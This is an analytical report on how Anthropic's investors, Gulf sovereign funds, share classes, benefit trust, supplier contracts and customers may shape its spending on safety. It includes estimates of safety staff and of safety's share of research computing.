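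The new money came from the two countries that Amodei had named. Anthropic did not name a Saudi fund among its investors in any of the three rounds, and the Saudi state-backed company Humain invested in a rival, xAI. This suggests that Anthropic continued to exclude Saudi money after the change of policy, at least for sizeable investments. The exclusion could not continue in the same form after the Nasdaq listing, because a listed company has little say over who buys its shares.

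### Whether the frontier required Gulf money

The $100 billion was an estimate of what the region could invest, and no single developer could have expected to get all of it. MGX's first fund, with $49 billion in commitments, is less than half that size and has already invested in 14 companies. $100 billion would have been nearly a fifth of everything Qatar's fund managed in September 2025.

Anthropic certainly received much less from the Gulf. Series F, G and H together raised at most $93 billion from financial and sovereign investors worldwide, and the Gulf's share of that is unknown. Semafor still listed the company as one of three "frontier model frontrunners" in June 2026. Anthropic had also spent very little of its investors' money, and Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at a positive $3.9 billion.

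This is hindsight, and Amodei had to decide in July 2025. Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) grew from about $1 billion in January to over $5 billion in August. It passed $47 billion the following May, but a cautious chief executive could not have planned on that. Unspent cash also helped Anthropic sign its contracts for computing. Even in mid-2026, one investor described Anthropic's spending on computing to Semafor as "a very delicate dance" between growing too fast and going bankrupt.

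The better defence of Amodei's claim is that if Anthropic had refused Gulf money while its rivals accepted it, those rivals could have bought more computing power, and Anthropic might have fallen behind even with enough money for its own plans. MGX has also co-led a $122 billion round for OpenAI, its fifth follow-on investment there, and joined a $20 billion round for xAI. An extra bidder can also push up the share price in a round, so that the company sells a smaller stake for the same cash.

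None of this shows that Gulf money was hard to replace. By November 2026 it plainly wasn't, because orders for the offering came to nearly seven times the shares available, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Gulf News, Varghese's newspaper. Investors inflate such orders because they expect to receive only a fraction of what they request, but even after a heavy discount there would still be plenty of buyers. There is no comparable measure for the summer of 2025. Anthropic very probably needed a great deal of capital, but the later record gives little support to the stronger claim that it needed Gulf capital in particular.

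### Whether safety required the frontier

A developer at the frontier can study the most capable models before outsiders see them. Its rivals may copy its safety practices to avoid losing customers or staff to it, and governments have a reason to ask its opinion. If Anthropic fell far behind, it would lose much of this access and influence.

Critics reply that another well-funded competitor makes every developer hurry. Moskovitz's call for Anthropic to slow down fits this view. Independent evaluators also do useful safety work without training frontier models, though they depend on developers for access to those models.

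The two sides could agree that being at the frontier matters and still disagree about the Gulf money, because the decision depended on how much influence on safety Anthropic would lose by falling behind. If refusing the money had left it three months behind OpenAI, it might have lost most of that influence or almost none. Nobody has measured this, and the argument for seeking the money holds only if the loss would have been large.

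The argument that more capital keeps Anthropic at the frontier, where it does the most good, would also support taking Saudi money, or money from almost anyone. Anthropic seems not to have gone that far, so its leaders must have weighed other considerations. Without knowing what those were, an outsider can't predict which offer the company would refuse next.

### Whether a minority stake brings leverage

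It is difficult to argue both that Anthropic needed Gulf money and that Gulf investors were harmless. If Anthropic would have fallen behind without these investors, they could have threatened to stay out of the next round, and the company would have had to take the threat seriously. They would have had little leverage if other investors could easily have replaced them, but then Anthropic could have done without their money.

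A defender could argue that this conflict is less serious for two reasons. Abu Dhabi and Qatar are separate investors, so Anthropic could play one off against the other. And a fund that has bought shares can't ask for its money back, so any leverage it has comes from the prospect of buying more. That prospect matters here because MGX took part in Series G, Series H and the public offering within ten months. Its influence, if any, was probably greatest before those rounds closed. With so much unspent cash, Anthropic has much less to fear from one disappointed investor.

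The Gulf funds have almost no formal power. MGX's newest shares carry votes, since the public offering consisted of Class A stock, which has one vote per share according to Anthropic's S-1. But those votes give MGX little influence because of the founders' majority and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. No Gulf fund joined the strategic investors in the private sale at the listing, to which Google and Nvidia committed $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

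A Gulf state could also gain influence by offering data centres along with its investment. The computing agreements that Anthropic announced with Series H were with Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX, none of which is a Gulf company. However, the Emirati fund MGX also owns part of SpaceX, and its directors were pleased in October 2026 with SpaceX's growing income from leasing computing capacity. MGX therefore gains slightly when Anthropic rents more of SpaceX's processors, whether for safety research or for selling Claude.

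It is unclear what MGX would want from Anthropic's safety budget. MGX has stakes in three competing developers and might want each of them to move as fast as possible. It might equally dislike a race in which they undercut one another, or worry that an accident at one would lead to regulation of all three. MGX said publicly that the Series H money would support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research" (interpretability is the study of how models work internally). That is close to the wording of Anthropic's own announcement, so it is weak evidence that MGX independently wants this research.

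The purposes Anthropic gave for each round don't show a consistent shift away from safety after Gulf funds invested, either. For Series F, when Qatar's fund came in, the company said it would deepen its safety research. For Series G, which MGX co-led, it mentioned frontier research, products and infrastructure, but not safety. For Series H, with MGX still investing, it listed safety and interpretability research first. These statements aren't binding, but an investor hostile to safety research would presumably have wanted it lower on the list.

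### The charge of hypocrisy

Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* complains that Amodei let money override conscience and that Anthropic is one more company dropping its ethics to pay for infrastructure. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, is milder and calls the dilemma troubling but potentially unavoidable. Both treat the decision as a reversal of earlier policy. That fairly describes Anthropic's fundraising, but Futurism makes the change look sharper than it was by comparing a refusal of Saudi money with a search for Emirati and Qatari money.

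The Decoder makes a more damaging comparison, between the message and Amodei's earlier argument that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. He had warned that authoritarian states might otherwise overpower democracies or use the technology to abuse their own people. A chief executive who believes this has an unusually strong reason not to make such states richer or give them a stake in a leading developer.

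In the message, Amodei responded by conceding the downside and saying, "I'm not thrilled about it". A fuller defence would distinguish profits from control. A government that owns 1% of Anthropic receives 1% of the gains, but it does not decide how Claude behaves or who may use it, so democracies can still set the terms. This defence holds as long as the stake brings no influence, which outsiders can't check while the funds' agreements with the company remain private.

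The enrichment that Amodei had predicted did happen. MGX's $20 billion gain is still on paper, some of it may belong to outside investors in MGX's funds, and the fund would also have earned something by investing the same money elsewhere. Even after generous deductions for all this, a state-backed fund from Abu Dhabi made billions of dollars from Anthropic's success.

### A principle that gave way before the investors arrived

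Amodei announced the new policy in July 2025, before Qatar's fund had invested and, judging by the announcements, before MGX had bought anything from the company. No report describes a Gulf investor asking for the change. Anthropic's leaders made the change themselves because they wanted capital they didn't yet have. This resembles the mechanism in which leaders adjust a company to suit its future funders, and it shows that Amodei was willing to give up a principle when Anthropic's place at the frontier seemed at risk.

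However, the principle concerned whose money to accept, not how much to spend on safety. If the money was meant to keep a safety-minded developer at the frontier, cutting safety to please investors would have defeated the purpose. More worryingly, the same reasoning could justify moving researchers or computing power from safety to products, on the grounds that Anthropic can do no good if it falls behind. Its leaders could reach that conclusion by watching OpenAI, even if no investor wanted it. The message therefore fits the view that competition determines safety spending at least as well as it fits the view that funders do.

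## What investors, suppliers and customers can make Anthropic do

Anthropic's charter and contracts determine what a backer can require of it, and many of these documents became public with the S-1 in October 2026. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists 33 exhibits, including an investors' rights agreement, five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, and the agreements behind the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' voting company. Anthropic blacked out prices, revenue targets and some other terms. US rules allow this only for confidential information that isn't material to investors, so Anthropic would find it hard to justify hiding a clause that gave a shareholder control over safety research.

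### A duty to weigh the public interest

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic says in its account of the trust that this legal structure lets the board consider wider harms when deciding, for example, whether to deploy an AI system.

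The duty sets no minimum for safety spending. Directors could probably satisfy it whether they cut the safety budget or doubled it, as long as they were informed and weighed the interests honestly. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million buys about 24,000 Anthropic shares, which almost any fund could afford. Investors can therefore sue if they think Anthropic is neglecting its mission, although courts rarely overturn this kind of judgement by directors. People harmed by the company's AI can't sue on this ground unless they also own enough stock.

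### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's charter separates ownership from control by dividing the stock into five classes.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public buyers, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly strategic investors | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
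| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The general vote elects the other three directors and settles most questions that go to stockholders. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F share. The founders keep this power even if they give away most of their wealth. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic equity.

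Public shareholders can decide a general vote in two situations. If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes. The share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder. The trust would still elect four directors, because its share has no expiry date.

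Amazon can't vote its Class N shares, but if it sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, they become Class A shares, which the buyer can vote. Amazon holds so much Anthropic stock that selling it quickly would probably push the price down and hurt every employee who owns shares. Amazon would also lose heavily. According to the quarterly filing that AllMind cites, it raised the book value of its Anthropic preferred stock by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, nearly three times everything it has paid in.

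### What the trust can do

The trust has five seats for trustees, who serve one-year terms they can renew without limit. Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and must first notify the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, which is allowed because Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies" from some independence rules. Founders also helped pick the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, says in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

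The trustees have changed since Anthropic announced the first five in 2023. Those five included Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, and Zach Robinson, who then ran an effective altruism organisation. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah (a global health executive who once helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell), the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One place was vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The change in trustees parallels the change in investors, but the trustees appoint their own successors, and no report suggests that an investor asked for any of these people.

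Trustees have no direct say over the safety budget. Under the S-1, they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. In principle, four determined directors could demand more safety research and replace a chief executive who refused. Frazier found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires managers to defer to the board about releasing a dangerous model.

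That power also depends on the trust filling its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board just before the listing. The trust, which is meant to protect Anthropic's mission from commercial pressure, had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were the Amodei siblings, who are founders, and Yasmin Razavi, an investor's representative. If the board split three to three, the chief executive could break the tie. Narasimhan had joined only in mid-April, so the trust's four directors served together for at most about seven weeks. For most of the year, the trust's directors could not outvote the other three.

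### Who can overrule the trust

Before the listing, stockholders held the "kill switch" over the trust that Fried and Reiter criticised. AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had published too little for outsiders to tell how easily stockholders could use the switch. Critics could reasonably suspect that the trust would survive only while it did nothing investors disliked.

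The company's outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, were more optimistic. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), they presented the trust as a way to fine-tune corporate governance, with trustees gradually gaining the power to elect a majority of the board. The trust was therefore weakest in 2023, when Google and Amazon replaced the altruists as the main funders.

The charter of September 2026 had no clause that let stockholders override the trust. The trust's share could become an ordinary one only if the trust and large majorities of several share classes agreed. loops inferred that any mechanism for ending the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was then confidential. Anthropic filed that agreement with the S-1 a few weeks later.

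In the listed company, outside investors can no longer overrule the trust by themselves. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees to do so together. Employees have their own vote through Class E stock, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described during the IPO planning as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. An employee who leaves for a competitor forfeits this stock.

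This arrangement protects the trust better from a public shareholder who wants quick profits than from Anthropic's own staff. If a trust-appointed board halted a profitable release, employees would be voting on the board's future just after it had lowered the value of their savings, though some would still back it.

Private stockholders had to approve the new structure. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking them to give the founders voting control. Its earlier article, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, says the purpose was to help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure, and that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. So Anthropic's investors agreed to give up formal power just before the company sold shares to the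 public. They may have trusted the founders, or they may have wanted the listing and judged the votes worth little in comparison.

### Investors on the board

Luke Muehlhauser, an early director, worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna. His employer connected him to an early backer, but he was not that backer's delegate. He was the last director with a clear tie to the altruist funders. He left in May 2024 to concentrate on his job at Open Philanthropy, and at the same time the trust named its first director, Kreps, the chief executive of the data company Confluent.

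Razavi, a partner at Spark Capital, joined the board with the Series C round in May 2023. She held a seat that belonged to the preferred stockholders, investors whose shares carried extra rights while Anthropic was private. By October 2026, her main special power was over new stock. If Anthropic issued certain new stock without her approval, such as stock for a new employee option plan, clauses protecting investors against dilution took effect.

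Razavi's position had once been stronger. Under earlier versions of the charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the preferred stockholders' director. A bare majority is only 60% of a five-member board and 57% of a seven-member one, so trust directors with a bare majority could not have passed such a decision without Razavi or at least one of the Amodeis. But Razavi could not have blocked a decision that the founders and the trust's directors all supported.

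A confidential agreement listed the decisions covered by this rule. In venture capital, such lists often include borrowing, selling the company and dismissing executives, and some include the annual budget. If Anthropic's list included the budget, an investor's director had a formal say in safety spending, but only when the rest of the board was divided. A venture firm held this power, which is the closest any investor has come to direct control of Anthropic. Amazon and Google invested far more but have never had a director.

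The preferred stockholders lost their reserved board seat at the listing. Stockholders now fill the three seats outside the trust's control by general vote, and the founders win any such vote when they agree. The founders could keep a venture investor on the board, but they could also remove that person at will. If investors' formal rights explain safety spending, then investors should have had the most influence on it between 2023 and the listing, and that influence should have dropped suddenly in November 2026.

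### Bills that fall due regardless

Suppliers have a different kind of power, because Anthropic can't train or run Claude without their machines. The technology analyst Patience puts Anthropic's computing commitments in the amended filing at roughly $895 billion, with the largest owed to Google, SpaceX and Amazon. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, reports that leases with Broadcom reach $161.2 billion. The payments run over many years, and Zinner reports from the final prospectus that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026.

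*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay some of these bills whether or not it uses the capacity. If it postpones a model out of caution, it still owes most of the rent and also loses the sales, so the contract makes a delay expensive even if nobody at Amazon objects.

The same contracts can also make safety research cheaper. Once Anthropic has paid for a processor, using it for an alignment experiment costs very little unless a paying customer would have used it instead. The cost of safety research therefore depends on spare capacity, which was scarce in late 2026. Patience cites a November survey by his firm, Futurum, in which 62% of companies using Claude said that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini.

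Anthropic can still afford to pause for a while. It had $131 billion on hand when it filed and expects to net about $117 billion from its listing. Together, these would cover the coming year's commitments about three and a half times. Over a 90-day pause, those commitments would come to $17 billion, or 7% of the cash. The pause would hurt the company, especially if a competitor released a better model during it, but Anthropic could get through it without any investor's permission.

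### Money with conditions

Several suppliers have promised finance that Anthropic can draw only under certain conditions. The table gives the position just after the listing.

| Supplier | Anthropic stock | Finance still available | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6%, non-voting | $15 billion | Amazon delivers agreed amounts of computing capacity |
| Google | 13.4%, non-voting | $10 billion | Google can require Anthropic to meet revenue targets |
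| AMD | $2.5 billion, non-voting | $2.5 billion | AMD delivers chips and Anthropic deploys them |
| Broadcom | About $1 billion, non-voting | Up to $42 billion in notes | The notes can only cover rent on Broadcom's equipment |
| SpaceX | None known | None known | Either side can end the supply on 90 days' notice |

Google's revenue targets for Anthropic create the most direct conflict with safety, because Anthropic could lose access to the money if it held back a model and missed its target. When Google promised $30 billion in April 2026, that was two-fifths of everything investors had paid Anthropic by then, enough that it might well have influenced a decision about a release. The money mattered less by the end of November, when the remaining $10 billion was about 4% of Anthropic's cash.

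The delivery milestones encourage Anthropic to grow by rewarding it for installing more machines, whether it uses the processors for safety research or to serve customers. Amazon's offer expires 30 months after a "liquidity event". If the listing counts as one, the offer expires in May 2029.

Broadcom is Anthropic's landlord, lender and shareholder. It lends through notes that let Anthropic postpone rent but provide no cash, and Anthropic adds the 9% annual interest to the debt. The rate rises to 13% for notes issued during the contract's "breach period". If Anthropic drew the full $42 billion then, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest. A lender in this position wants Anthropic to stay solvent and keep paying, which could make it wary of both reckless releases and long delays.

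SpaceX has the quickest way to hurt Anthropic. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), its two supply agreements with Anthropic are worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and termination notice is possible from January 2027 on the first and March on the second. Replacement capacity may not arrive in time, and SpaceX owns a competing AI developer, xAI. SpaceX isn't among Anthropic's known investors, so the hypothesis that funders set safety spending doesn't account for the pressure that such a supplier can apply.

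Anthropic limits what any single supplier can demand by spreading its computing capacity across several companies. Patience argues that this protects Anthropic, though he adds that the large cloud providers own most of the capacity and so have considerable influence over Anthropic's costs. Amazon and Google would also lose huge contracts, and damage their own stakes in Anthropic, if they cut it off. Some smaller suppliers have even less power over Anthropic. For example, it may cancel a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, which missed a deadline.

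Anthropic's need for new capital probably now puts less pressure on it than its need for computing capacity. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of Anthropic's computing. If that is right, a supplier who threatens to withhold capacity has more leverage over Anthropic than an investor who threatens to withhold cash. Zinner cautions that having contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

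### Amazon's 12% cap

Rijo also reports that Amazon "caps its stake at 12%", while the final prospectus lists the stake as 14.6%. The two percentages can't measure the same thing, or Amazon would have been in breach of the cap on the day of the listing.

Amazon's 14.6% stake is compatible with the 12% cap if the cap is based on a larger share count. The prospectus divides Amazon's holding by the shares outstanding, but a contract might also count shares set aside for employees or future conversions, which lowers every holder's percentage. Those extra shares would have to add about 22% to the total to turn 14.6% into 12%, which is a lot but not absurd for a company that pays its staff partly in stock. Alternatively, the cap may cover only what Amazon can acquire under its latest financing agreement, not shares from its earlier notes. Either way, 14.6% is the right figure for Amazon's ownership,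 and the 12% cap doesn't limit the stake as the prospectus measures it.

The difference hardly affects Amazon's influence, because its shares carry no general votes at either percentage. It could affect future funding, because Amazon might have to supply some of its remaining $15 billion in another form if the cap limits new purchases.

### What regulators found

Two competition authorities with powers to demand private documents examined these relationships. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. They found that the cloud companies had received significant equity, some revenue-sharing rights and, to varying degrees, certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. They also found that developers had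 to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services.

The staff worried that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lacked. Their findings confirm that strategic investors can have influence without votes. A right to be consulted about a product launch might affect safety work, though an exclusive right to sell a model through one cloud service probably would not. But the report was about competition, and its published findings are too general to show whether Amazon or Google ever had a say in Anthropic's research budget.

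Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can review a partnership as a merger if one company gains "material influence" over another's commercial policy, which requires much less than a majority stake. In September 2024 it decided that it had no jurisdiction over Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK turnover was too small and the two companies' combined share of supply was too low. It therefore didn't need to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

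In Google's case the authority went further, concluding in November 2024 that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic through the partnership. Because the threshold for material influence is fairly low, this is the strongest independent evidence that a large strategic investor did not control the company. However, the decision predates Google's 2026 investment, and a regulator reviewing the current contracts would have to consider revenue targets and a much larger computing bill.

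### Whether customers have replaced investors

Customers paid Anthropic $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Investors put in roughly $110 billion between January and the end of May, but most of that money stayed in reserve. Computing and infrastructure cost about twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 but 55% of revenue a year later, which left some money for salaries and research. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, more than in the whole first half of the year.

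Anthropic could therefore pay today's safety researchers from revenue without raising more money, but its growth plans require more than current sales bring in. A year of sales at the third quarter's pace would bring in about $67 billion, before paying any staff, while $70.7 billion in commitments to suppliers would fall due over the following twelve months. Anthropic needs either further growth or its investors' cash to meet those commitments.

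Sales also affect what investors are willing to do. They help determine the share price, and sales that meet Google's targets can unlock finance. More revenue gives Anthropic greater freedom to refuse an investor's request, but it also makes the company's access to capital depend more on pleasing customers. A fall in sales would reduce both that freedom and its access to capital.

Customers can act faster than shareholders because many can switch to another model within weeks. Mowshowitz links the slower revenue growth in the third quarter (45%) partly to users' dislike of several Claude models and to a strong competing model from OpenAI. If he is right, disappointment with a product can slow Anthropic's revenue growth within one quarter.

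The argument that customer demand explains safety spending rests partly on Anthropic's statement in its S-1 that enterprises may be drawn by its "safety-focused positioning". A bank that lets Claude handle its records, for example, has good reason to pay for a model that resists manipulation and doesn't invent transactions.

But Anthropic made the remark itself, in a document meant to sell shares. Investors who worry that spending on safety brings no return would be reassured to hear that it attracts business. Better evidence would be contracts that Anthropic won because of its safety record, or customers who paid more for a safer model when a cheaper one performed equally well. The slowdown in the third quarter is evidence only about the quality of the models, and the Futurum survey shows that many customers want more capacity.

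Even if customers pay for safety, they mostly pay to prevent failures they would notice, such as leaked data or deleted files. Anthropic would need another reason to keep funding research into whether a future system might deceive its developers.

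## Counts of Anthropic's safety staff and computing

Showing whether safety work lost ground as Anthropic's backers changed requires counts of staff and processors, because contracts show only what the backers could have demanded. Tracking staffing requires yearly counts of safety staff, research staff and all staff. Outsiders have decent estimates of Anthropic's total staff but almost no data on how many do research or work on safety. For computing, Anthropic has published a figure for a single week in July 2026.

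### Total staff since 2021

Anthropic had about 40 employees when it raised its Series B in April 2022. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, reported that headcount had grown from 85 at the start of the year to 300. That year was almost certainly 2023, since a company with about 40 people in April 2022 could plausibly have had 85 by the start of 2023.

Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* gives outside estimates of 617 employees in 2023 and 4,747 in June 2026. Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, also puts Anthropic's latest growth at 146.1%. That implies about 1,930 employees at the start of that growth period, probably some time in 2025.

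| Date | Employees | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | About 40 | Reports from the time of Series B |
| Start of 2023 (probable year) | 85 | Pasricha |
| Later in 2023 (probable year) | 300 | Pasricha |
| 2023 | 617 | Revelio Labs |
| Probably 2025 | About 1,930, calculated from a growth rate | Revelio Labs |
| June 2026 | 4,747 | Revelio Labs |
| November 2026 | More than 5,000 | Nolan |

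Revelio Labs' total for 2023 is twice Pasricha's. Anthropic may have kept hiring after Pasricha's report, or Revelio may count contractors and others whom the company would leave out. A hypothetical 60 safety staff would make up 20% of Pasricha's total but only about 10% of Revelio's, so switching sources would halve the calculated safety share even if staffing stayed the same.

By either figure, headcount at least tripled in 2023, growing faster than in any later period in the table. The altruists also stopped being the main funders that year, so the effects of the two changes would be very hard to separate, even with a perfect count of safety staff.

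### Which teams count as safety

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a count of its safety staff for any year. A figure of about 265 safety researchers circulates online, but it has no published source, so it can't serve as evidence. A better count would depend on which teams are included, and there are reasonable arguments for and against including nearly all of them.

| Team | Its work | Reason to count it | Reason to leave it out |
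|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Studies the risks of AI models and ways to keep future ones well behaved | It aims directly at keeping AI under control | Well-behaved models also sell better |
| Interpretability | Studies how models work internally | It might expose a model that deceives its developers | It can also help engineers fix ordinary faults |
| Frontier red team | Stress-tests models to find out what they can do | It can find dangers before a release | It also measures how good the product is |
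| Safeguards | Detects and blocks misuse of released models | It prevents harm today | Most companies with a product this powerful would need such a team |
| Societal impacts and policy | Studies effects on people and deals with governments | It may influence rules on catastrophic risk | Much of the work concerns everyday use or the company's own interests |

The descriptions of the alignment, interpretability, red team and societal impacts teams follow Anthropic's *Research* page. The page also lists an engineering team that makes Claude "reliable and trustworthy". A broader count could include those engineers as safety staff, which would sharply increase safety's share.

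Any of these definitions would work for measuring a trend, as long as the same one applied every year. Comparing a broad count from the early years with a narrow one from 2026, or the reverse, would distort the trend. In a company of 40 people, one person might both study alignment and train the main model, while a company of 5,000 has separate teams for these jobs. Some of the early generalists would therefore count as safety staff under a broad definition but not under a narrow one.

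The research page gives only the number of posts by each team. Alignment has 50, the frontier red team 39 and interpretability 35, which together make 124 of the 232 posts the page attributes to teams, or 53%. This doesn't show that half of Anthropic's researchers work on safety. The company has good reason to publish safety research, which others can use and which improves its reputation, and equally good reason to withhold methods that make models more capable. A post can also represent two weeks' work by one person or a year's work by twenty.

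Accounts of Anthropic's early culture describe employees' backgrounds rather than their work. Nolan writes that most early employees came from the AI safety community, but someone who joined because they worried about catastrophe might still have spent 2022 building the systems that trained Claude. The early staff's backgrounds make a high safety share in those years more likely, but we can't calculate a percentage from them.

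The closest thing to an independent estimate of Anthropic's safety staff covers the whole industry. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column published in March, Olson (2026) made a rough estimate that everyone at generative AI companies who focuses on making the technology safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Olson compares the investment in safety roles to "a rounding error" beside the money spent on making systems more powerful. A large airliner seats 300 to 400 people, so if the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic's own safety staff numbered in the low hundreds at most in early 2026. The flight comparison is loose, though, and if safeguards and policy staff were counted, the total might not fit on one plane.

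### Two ratios within the safety share

Hiring outside research can pull down safety's share of all staff, and so can moving researchers away from safety. Simple arithmetic separates the two effects:

safety staff ÷ all staff = (safety staff ÷ research staff) × (research staff ÷ all staff)

The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Small company | The same company, grown |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 100 | 5,000 |
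| Research staff | 60 | 1,500 |
| Safety staff | 30 | 375 |
| Safety's share of research | 50% | 25% |
| Research's share of the company | 60% | 30% |
| Safety's share of all staff | 30% | 7.5% |

Safety staff increased more than twelvefold, but their share of the company fell from 30% to 7.5%. Researchers' share of the company halved, as did the share of researchers working on safety, so each change accounts for half of the proportional decline. If the company had kept half its researchers on safety, it would now have 750 safety staff, or 15% of the total. The fall from 30% to 15% therefore reflects growth outside research, which any company with a successful product would go through. Only the further fall to 7.5% reflects a choice about what researchers should work on.

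A critic could correctly say that Anthropic's safety share had fallen sharply, and its chief executive could correctly reply that the company had never employed so many safety researchers. Neither claim would show whether research priorities had changed, which most needs explaining.

The equation holds for any definition of safety staff, but safety's share of research is a true share only if all the safety staff are researchers. Policy specialists and people who review misuse reports usually aren't, so an analyst would have to either count them in both the safety and research totals or track them separately.

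The ways funders might influence Anthropic lead to different predictions about the two ratios. The table assumes that the investors care more about growth than about safety. For an investor who wants more safety work, "falls" becomes "rises" in the first column of predictions.

| Kind of influence | Safety's share of research | Research's share of the company | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An investor uses a board seat or contract to demand less safety work | Falls | Little change | After the investor gains the right |
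| Funding depends on revenue targets | May fall, if researchers move to products | Falls | While the targets apply |
| Leaders prepare the company for investors it hopes to attract | Falls | May fall | Before the money arrives |
| Investors choose a company that already suits them | No change | No change | None |

A fall in research's share of the company is poor evidence that funders' wishes matter, because money from any investor can pay for a sales force. A fall in safety's share of research would be much better evidence, particularly if it came soon after a new kind of investor put money in and no competitor had just released a stronger model.

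Outsiders know least about that ratio. Anthropic surveyed 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026, so it had at least that many research staff, but this minimum is far too low to be useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation that breaks down spending at AI companies, could not separate Anthropic's staffing costs from its other expenses, so the published totals don't show what the company pays all its employees, let alone its safety researchers.

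### The 6% estimate for July 2026

Safety research needs computing as well as staff. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety research took about 6% of the computing the company used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. The paper also covers how much AI research AI itself performs and how well people oversee AI agents.

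According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic tallied the computing it used that week. Its safety total excluded work that advanced both safety and capability, as well as the computing that runs safety classifiers, the systems that screen Claude's conversations for misuse. Anthropic therefore calls the estimate conservative. The percentage is a share of research and development computing, so it doesn't count the computing that serves customers.

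*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a thorough version of such a tally. The company would log every job in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) and convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities and other work, the company would estimate how much hardware stood idle, and an outside auditor would check the result. Like Anthropic, Dean and Larsen count mixed work as capabilities. They want to verify a slowdown in AI development, which a developer could evade by relabeling useful capability research as safety.

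Their strict rule makes sense for that purpose, but it is less suited to judging Anthropic's priorities, because a measure of safety effort should include at least part of the mixed work. Under a broader definition the share would be higher than 6%, but Anthropic has published nothing that shows how much higher.

Dean and Larsen's illustrative disclosure shows that a company could truthfully publish different figures for safety's share of its computing, depending on what it counts as safety and whether it divides by research computing or all computing. In their example, capabilities research takes 64% of all computing, research with minimal effect on capabilities 4%, safeguard classifiers another 4%, and customers and idle machines nearly all the rest. The non-capabilities research makes up 6% of research computing. Counting the classifiers as safety brings the share of all computing to 8%.

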